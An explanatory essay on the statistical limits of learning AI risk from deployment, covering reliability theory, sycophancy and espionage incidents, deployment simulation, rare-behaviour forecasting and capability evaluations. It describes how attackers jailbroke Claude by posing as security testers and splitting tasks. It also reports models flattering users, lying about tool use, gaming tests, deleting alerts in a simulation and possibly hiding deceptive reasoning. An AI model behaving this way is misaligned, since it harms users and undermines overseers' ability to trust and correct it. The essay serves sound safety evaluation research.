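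Butler and Finelli also examined the method most like iterative deployment, in which programmers run software until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and use the trend to predict how reliable the software has become. In data from one earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers had removed one bug to less than 0.1% after six. But by extending the trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

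Common faults tend to show up first. Once programmers have fixed them, the software fails less often, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. The only way they could see to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards without the fix causing a failure.

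Littlewood and Strigini also asked what somebody with no prior opinion should expect after a clean test. Under their assumptions, if a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of failing before it has run for another t₀. The 70 million uses in the pilot equal about 1 hour and 41 minutes of traffic at full scale. By this reasoning, a developer that released the model to everyone after the pilot should expect an even chance of the harm occurring within that much time.

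Nobody would believe this about a pandemic, because people already know other relevant things, such as how few people want to start one and how hard it is. That knowledge may be sound, but it did not come from the pilot.

Driverless cars are a more familiar case, and we can compare them with human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

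That figure assumes the cars kill nobody. If they do have fatal crashes, at about the same rate as human drivers, engineers would need to see about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than people, engineers would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

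Kalra and Paddock found that far fewer miles were needed for less serious harm. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury and 1.6 million without a crash would be enough for each comparison. The fleet could cover these distances in two months and one month, respectively. Companies have since driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute's researchers still had to work laboriously to adjust for differences in how companies and human drivers report crashes. Companies other than Waymo did not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody could calculate their crash rates.

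Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", but they did not reject learning from use. They recommended simulations and other tests, and thought pilot studies might be an essential step before widespread release. They also wanted regulations that changed as evidence came in. Defenders of iterative deployment could accept all of this. But driverless cars have one advantage over AI models, because the harm from an ordinary crash is bounded.

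### Adding evidence from before release

The best reply to these calculations is that a sensible developer would also consider test results, its knowledge of how it built the system, and its experience with earlier models. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the record of use. Analysts start with a prior, which states how likely they think each possible failure rate is before they see the record. They then update it according to how well each rate would explain the record.

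The prior can greatly change the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on medical scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have taken the new one without any. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. But doctors might reasonably expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and be 95% sure that its risk is less than five times as high. With that prior, the same 167 patients give a bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth as high.

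Statisticians sometimes try to avoid this dependence by choosing a prior meant to reflect no opinion. Winkler and colleagues show that this does not work when no failures have been observed. Different priors of this kind, all with respectable defenders, gave upper bounds for the contrast agent ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. The choice of prior would hardly matter if there had been many failures.

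Zhao and colleagues propose a more cautious method, which they developed for driverless cars. An assessor states only how confident they are, before the test, that the system meets an engineering goal. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a clean record, measured in years at full scale, their formula is approximately:

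confidence afterwards = c·e^(−gT) / [c·e^(−gT) + (1 − c)·e^(−mT)]

Here c is the confidence beforehand, g is the goal in events per year, m is the highest rate the developer will accept, and T is the number of clean years. Suppose the goal is 0.001 catastrophes a year and the highest acceptable rate is 0.01. The formula then gives:

| Confidence before release | Confidence after one clean year | Clean years to reach 95% |
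|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.2% | 327 |
| 90% | 90.1% | 83 |
| 94% | 94.1% | 21 |

Good evidence from before release can therefore cut the wait from centuries to decades. But a clean year barely changes the developer's confidence, and a clean week at 1% of traffic changes it by less than one part in a million. A developer can reach 95% confidence only by starting nearly that confident or by waiting a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with different assumptions. They found that after 1,000 clean hours, an observer can give a system an even chance of running for a million hours without failure only if they believed that, or very nearly, before the test.

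The same method works well for more common harms. If the goal is one event a year and the limit is ten, a developer that starts at 50% confidence reaches 95% after about four clean months. Zhao and colleagues say that prior knowledge makes some reliability claims practical to verify, but that other targets remain too high. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving.

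A developer might try to justify a strong prior by pointing to its earlier models, none of which caused a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. Someone who started with no opinion of the method should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten harmless models, this is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the eleventh will be dangerous. The 8% depends on the assumption of initial ignorance, and a better-informed person might choose a much lower number. But the formula also assumes that the eleventh model is like the first ten, and a developer usually releases a new model because it can do things the old ones could not.

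A developer might instead multiply the failure rates of its safeguards, which is valid only if they fail independently. If refusal training fails on one dangerous request in 1,000 and a separate filter misses one in 1,000, independence would mean that both fail together on only one in a million. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea in aviation, where separate teams write several versions of a program and a computer chooses among their outputs by vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two given versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

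Experiments suggest that failures usually aren't independent. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat the next. A disguised request could likewise get past both a model's refusal training and a filter.

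Prior evidence is more convincing when it concerns something simple. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a driverless car's separate safety system, which only stops the car and which engineers can check by conventional methods. Developers can also avoid needing such high reliability from complicated software. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection as well. The equivalent for an AI agent is to remove its access to anything it could use to cause a catastrophe. When the risk is that a model gives advice on weapons, the developer has to rely mainly on capability tests, whose small samples also create uncertainty.

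### Counting near misses

A developer can learn about the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because most disasters require several things to go wrong and some of these precursor events are common enough to count. In road tests of driverless cars, a trained driver takes over when the car seems about to fail, and engineers can then work out whether it would have crashed. Similarly, when a monitoring system stops an AI agent, the developer can work out whether the agent would have caused harm.

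It is hard to estimate the rate of disasters from the rate of their precursors. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers had about 71 reported injuries for each death. If driverless cars had the same ratio, engineers could estimate deaths by counting injuries. But Kalra and Paddock also mention cyberattacks as a new cause of crashes. An attacker who took over a whole fleet could kill many people after years in which the cars had hardly injured anyone, and engineers could not have predicted those deaths from the old ratio.

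Trends in precursors can mislead too. Zhao and colleagues find that predictions of how often human drivers will have to take over from driverless cars are useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions. Drivers may take over less often because the cars have improved, or because they have started to trust the cars too much. Developers who extrapolate forecasts from samples of conversations need to check for similar problems.

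Developers also have to judge whether a precursor is a false alarm. The newborn daughter of Smith, one of the three statisticians who wrote about the contrast agent, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate gave her only about a 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using a prior based on medical advice. The cautious assumption about the test made the alarm seem less serious. A developer that assumes its monitoring system often raises false alarms could dismiss a real one in the same way.

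Suppose the pilot week of the service with a billion uses a day includes 700 attempts to get help with a pathogen, and seven get past the safeguards. At the same rate, about 36,500 attempts a year would succeed at full scale. Counting these precursors is much more informative than observing that no outbreak has occurred. The developer can see which safeguards failed, repair them, and check whether the number falls.

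Most of the people making those attempts would be curious, or would have no way to use the answers. The expected number of catastrophes would stay below 0.01 a year only if fewer than one in 3.65 million successful attempts led to a catastrophe. The pilot cannot show that the chance is that low, because seven successful attempts that led to no outbreak are consistent with a chance as high as one in three. The developer has to find out by other means how much the answers would help someone who meant to use them.

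## Using user feedback and production data to find and forecast failures

A company that runs a model on its own computers collects production data, which are records of how people use the model and how it responds. To count near misses, the company first has to find them among millions of ordinary conversations. It can use ratings, A/B tests, complaints and abuse detection, but none of these catches every failure.

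### Faults that users like

A rating records whether a user liked an answer at the time. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users cannot rate later consequences, and people outside the conversation cannot rate the answer. An A/B test of a chatbot has much the same limits, because it compares two versions largely by their ratings and by how much people use them. People may use a model more because it helps them or flatters them. Complaints contain more detail and can come from anyone, but someone first has to recognise the fault and object to it.

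OpenAI ran into these limits in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

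Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it. The company weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and released the update.

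OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the first users receiving the update and the end of the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the rollback.

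Real use exposed a fault that the formal tests had missed, and OpenAI reversed the update within days, so defenders of iterative deployment can reasonably count this as a success. But a small trial is supposed to catch faults while few people are exposed to them, and in this trial the fault looked like an improvement. OpenAI recognised the problem only after it had released the update to everyone. It had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to evaluate it, so neither step was likely to catch a fault that pleased users. The rollback also could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

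OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also said that it tests extensively for known severe risks before launch, and that real use helps it notice subtler problems such as changes in tone.

### Misuse that monitoring caught

In abuse detection, automated classifiers flag suspicious requests and patterns of activity, and investigators then examine the accounts involved. It is the most useful live signal of misuse because it doesn't depend on user feedback, and people who misuse a model successfully have no reason to complain.

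The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the group responsible, which it calls GTG-1002, is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

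The attackers got past Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms who were testing defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In a shorter account, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

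By the time Anthropic understood the campaign, Claude had mapped victims' networks, collected passwords, copied private data and sorted it by intelligence value. It had also created a hidden account that would let the attackers return to one victim's systems. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams. During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. Bans cut off attackers' access to Claude, but they do not recover stolen files or close hidden accounts on victims' systems.

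Monitoring probably prevented further intrusions, and it gave the victims a warning they might not otherwise have had. But the attackers were conspicuous because they made thousands of requests, often several per second, and this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Someone who wanted help with a pathogen might need to ask only a few dozen questions, spread over several weeks and worded like a student's. Anthropic did not say when the campaign had started, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. The company pointed out that it could see only what people did with Claude, so it would miss any part of an attack that used another company's model.

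### Simulating a release with real conversations

Ratings, complaints and abuse reports all arrive after people have started using a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses production data from an old model to forecast the behaviour of a new one. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

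1. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cuts each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The company adds any new kinds to its list, settles how it will recognise each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. If 20 in 100,000 replies contain harassment, it forecasts a rate of 20 per 100,000 after release.
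5. If the company releases the model, it measures real conversations in the same way and compares the results with its forecasts.

The method covers ordinary uses that nobody would have thought to test. Unlike most tests before release, it also lets a company check its own forecasts. Nobody receives the simulated replies, so a bad one does no harm.

Real conversations also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. The researchers also found signs of the model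 reasoning about its developers' oversight in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62 to 76% of the records from alignment tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime, and nine concerned the model's conduct, such as lying about its use of tools. Another AI model graded the replies. They revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release to include improvements to the simulation, but fixed them before looking at the real results. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

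These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

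The first three forecasts would have been very useful to someone deciding whether to release the model, but the last two were badly wrong. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched. The simulated rate was far below the previous model's rate, but the real rate was more than three times the previous model's and 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulation software and the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed the main suspected cause, and that with a perfect copy of the live system the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models.

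Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with an older set of tests made up of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where they had recorded no failures by any model and so predicted no change.

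A developer cannot know in advance which behaviours will change that much. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the older tests in 16, a much narrower lead. The simulation also estimated GPT-5.4's rates somewhat better than the older tests did. The researchers caution against treating this as confirmed, because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the results.

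The simplest forecast is that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this forecast, but they found no support for that. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the simple forecast hard to beat. The simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these behaviours, so the method is still worth using, but they should not base a release decision on a single forecast from it.

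The method can also miss rare misbehaviour. After releasing GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would notice any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They could be confident of getting ten cases only if a type was common enough to produce about 20 on average, a rate of roughly 0.003%. On a service with a billion uses a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 30,000 times a day. The assumption about the audit is also optimistic. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

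Williams and colleagues write that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. By the rule of three, a developer would need to simulate 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. On a service with a billion conversations a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day. Williams and colleagues do not claim that their method can rule out a catastrophe, and OpenAI describes it as "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial tests and targeted work on rare risks.

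### Agents and outside auditors

Agents are harder to simulate because they may make hundreds of calls to other software in one task. The developer cannot let an unreleased agent act on live systems, since it might do the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict, so OpenAI has another AI model imitate the other software's responses. In a trial with about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using a coding agent, Williams and colleagues gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past responses from the same kinds of software, and read-only access to networks. They then had a third model try to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of this help.

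*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, simulates customers to test its service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed calls to other software before customers encountered them. But the bank's other systems return artificial responses during these tests, so the simulation cannot show how an agent's actions would affect a real account. Nubank uses the simulation to screen out bad versions and still bases its release decisions on what happens to customers.

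Outside auditors usually can't see users' conversations with a company's models. Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. With 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts of which of two models would behave better were correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

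An auditor could therefore get a rough picture of a model's common faults without the developer's cooperation. Outsiders usually cannot read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and that reasoning helps graders recognise dishonesty. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. The researchers compared WildChat only with ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so WildChat may be a poor guide to agents or to other companies' models.

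### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test in which nothing goes wrong can still contain evidence about rare failures. An AI model can reply differently to the same prompt, so it may refuse 999 times and give a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it for each prompt in a small test and use the highest values to forecast what will happen with far more prompts.

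Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a one-in-10^6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a one-in-10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the prompt is ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last prompt would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, even though the developer may not have seen any harmful answers in the test.

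Jones and colleagues justify this pattern with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Riskier prompts have higher scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples come to follow a known curve called the Gumbel distribution. If that happens here, then among the highest scores

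log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a release with n prompts, the riskiest prompt should have about the score that only 1 in n prompts exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the forecast for that score, −(log n + b)/a.

The researchers tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers tested between 100 and 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores produced forecasts that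 were too low 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one reply across a whole release is harmful. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

For a developer with a clean test, this is a real advance on counting failures, because forecasting can identify a problem before it occurs. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the researchers never checked a forecast for a release more than 1,000 times larger than the test. They think the method should extend to billions of prompts, but that would mean extrapolating much further than anyone has checked. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is only a rough substitute for the probability of useful instructions.

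The forecasts also assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain how the method fails if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a release with 10 billion would contain about 100. The line would then describe only ordinary prompts. If a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind, a better forecasting method cannot solve the problem.

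Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low, although they had extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050. They propose training models to make their worst behaviour easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, one of them a game about keeping a password secret.

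Another approach is to make rare failures more common during the test, then correct for this in the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. The researchers sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate a harmful-answer probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas the same number of samples from the original model would most likely have contained no harmful answers. But each estimate applies to only one prompt, so the developer still has to know which prompts to worry about.

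Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for progressively worse behaviour in stages. At each stage, they keep the prompts that produce the worst behaviour and generate similar ones. If they keep the worst tenth each time, after four stages they reach behaviour with a probability of about 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. They used the method to study models that ramble or repeat themselves. Their probabilities apply to artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

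### Catastrophic risks that these forecasts miss

Neither deployment simulation nor Jones and colleagues' extrapolation can show that a model will not help someone make a pathogen. People who might try are very rare in past conversations, and probably even rarer in OpenAI's sample than in its overall traffic, because the sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A careful attacker could easily be in one of these groups. None of the 20 categories dealt specifically with biological weapons.

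Jones and colleagues studied prompts about dangerous substances, and a developer could write any number of prompts about pathogens and use their method to forecast how often the model would give a forbidden answer. The forecast would not measure uplift, because it cannot show whether the answer would help a novice more than a textbook would, or whether the novice could do the laboratory work.

Both methods also have trouble with new capabilities. People stop asking a model for things it cannot do, so records of an old model contain few requests that only its successor could fulfil. A new model that can plan a laboratory experiment or take over a computer network may also attract people who had no use for the old one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even special techniques for estimating rare events would be insufficient if a new capability creates a rare danger that old conversations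 do not bring out.

Deployment simulation can also miss a cyberattack because its graders judge only the last reply in each conversation. GTG-1002 divided its attacks into tasks that each looked legitimate, so a simulation that included some of them might have recorded Claude's replies as good technical help. The attackers also used a cover story to get past Claude's training. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who tailor their prompts to a model, so their forecasts may be too low for attackers like GTG-1002.

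If a model deceives its developer, the measurements become unreliable. Williams and colleagues say graders often need a model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The measured rate of deception would then fall while the real rate stayed the same or rose. A model might also misbehave only in rare situations, such as when it finds a way to copy itself unnoticed. That would be the kind of rare input Schwarzer and Niekum describe, and ordinary conversations might contain no sign of the misbehaviour.

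Production data can't help at all once somebody has stolen a model's weights, because the thief's conversations never reach the developer.

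## Measuring dangerous capabilities before release

Ordinary use reveals little about what a skilled attacker could do with a model, because ordinary users seldom try to misuse it in such ways. Developers can find out by trying it themselves before release. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. They need different tests to find out whether it would do so of its own accord.

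OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Astra, describes one such evaluation. OpenAI's security experts gave the model the source code of a widely used web browser, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to find unknown flaws and use them to break in. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. Someone using Astra to repair a website never asks for anything like this, and if a criminal did, the developer might learn of the ability only from the attack.

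A pilot release without incidents proves little, partly because it may include no capable attackers. In a capability test, however, someone always plays the attacker. The developer still has to estimate by other means how many real attackers there are and how well its safeguards would stop them.

The procedure has seven steps. The developer writes a threat model, sets a threshold, chooses tasks that stand in for the danger, gets the model to perform as well as it can on them, compares the result with what people can do without the model, leaves a margin for capabilities users will add later, and then decides whether to release the model.

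### Describing the threat and setting the threshold

A threat model sets out who might cause the harm, by what route, and at which points an AI model could help. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), each one required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI also concluded that it should assess whole campaigns rather than single actions. This fits the case of GTG-1002, whose separate tasks looked harmless.

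Past incidents keep a threat model realistic, but developers also need to anticipate attacks that nobody has carried out yet, and they have few good methods for doing so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and says that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Production data can help developers identify new kinds of misuse, as it did when OpenAI discovered medical spam.

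A mistake in the threat model is hard to spot from test scores, because developers design the tests around the same assumptions. In biology, OpenAI assumes that one of a novice's main obstacles is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up by practice and rarely write down. If the real obstacle were buying the materials, a model could score very well on tests of laboratory knowledge without adding much to the risk.

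A capability threshold can be a description or a number. OpenAI describes its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in words. A model meets it by doing either of two things without a person guiding it:

- finding unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems and building working exploits for them;
- devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

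A description refers directly to the harm and does not go out of date when a particular test does, but people can argue about words such as "many" after seeing the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the highest probability they will accept for a given severity of harm. Outsiders could then see if a company relaxed its standard.

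A developer could fairly argue that nobody knows how to calculate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic, so a number would look more exact than it is. OpenAI describes capability levels in words and also sets "indicative" scores on particular tests, which signal that a model may have reached one of those levels. These scores are also partly guesswork. OpenAI says it is difficult to set them for three of its newest biology tests, for which it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

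### Choosing tasks that stand in for the danger

Nobody can find out whether a model would help start a pandemic by starting one, so developers choose proxies, which are safer tasks that need some of the same abilities. The main kinds have different weaknesses:

| Proxy | In its favour | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Cheap, and easy to repeat for each new model | The model may know the answer when the user could not carry it out |
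| Capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a small system to find a hidden text | A computer can mark them | They test single skills along routes planned in advance |
| Simulated networks | The model has to link many steps | They usually have no defenders and less clutter than a real network |
| Expert-led attacks on real software | Closest to the actual threat | Slow, and limited to a few targets |
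| Trials with human volunteers | They measure uplift directly | They take months, and newer models appear in the meantime |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated tests, which can keep up with frequent changes to a model, with slower expert studies that check whether the automated tests measure the right things.

Critics object that models quickly outgrow these tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's best score on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its set of exercises because it was saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart.

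A low score on an easy test is good evidence of safety, because a model that could run a whole attack should be able to do the test's exercises. A high score removes that evidence without showing that the model is dangerous, so the developer then needs a harder test to find out. In February, OpenAI called excelling on all three of its main cyber tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. Developers can keep replacing saturated tests, but each replacement takes more work. Finding the limits of a model that can do exercises in minutes may require a realistic network and days of work.

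A model may also have seen the answers during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different, publicly known flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

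Testers can catch some of these errors only by reading the records of what a model did. In a protein design test, early versions of a model inferred that each question had exactly one right answer because a setting's label included "single_true". In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex triggered too many alarms to finish the task, then found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. The exposed key was a fault in the simulation, but real networks have such faults too, so the model's use of it was also evidence of skill.

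### Bringing out the most a model can do

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it. Testers try to elicit a model's full ability with prompts, tools or further training. Critics consider weak elicitation one of the most serious faults of capability testing, since a determined attacker may try harder than a testing team with a deadline.

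Testers can let the model use more computing power, which developers measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in one of its sets of cyber tests, so that it can compare them over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and on the sixth as well when the limit was removed.

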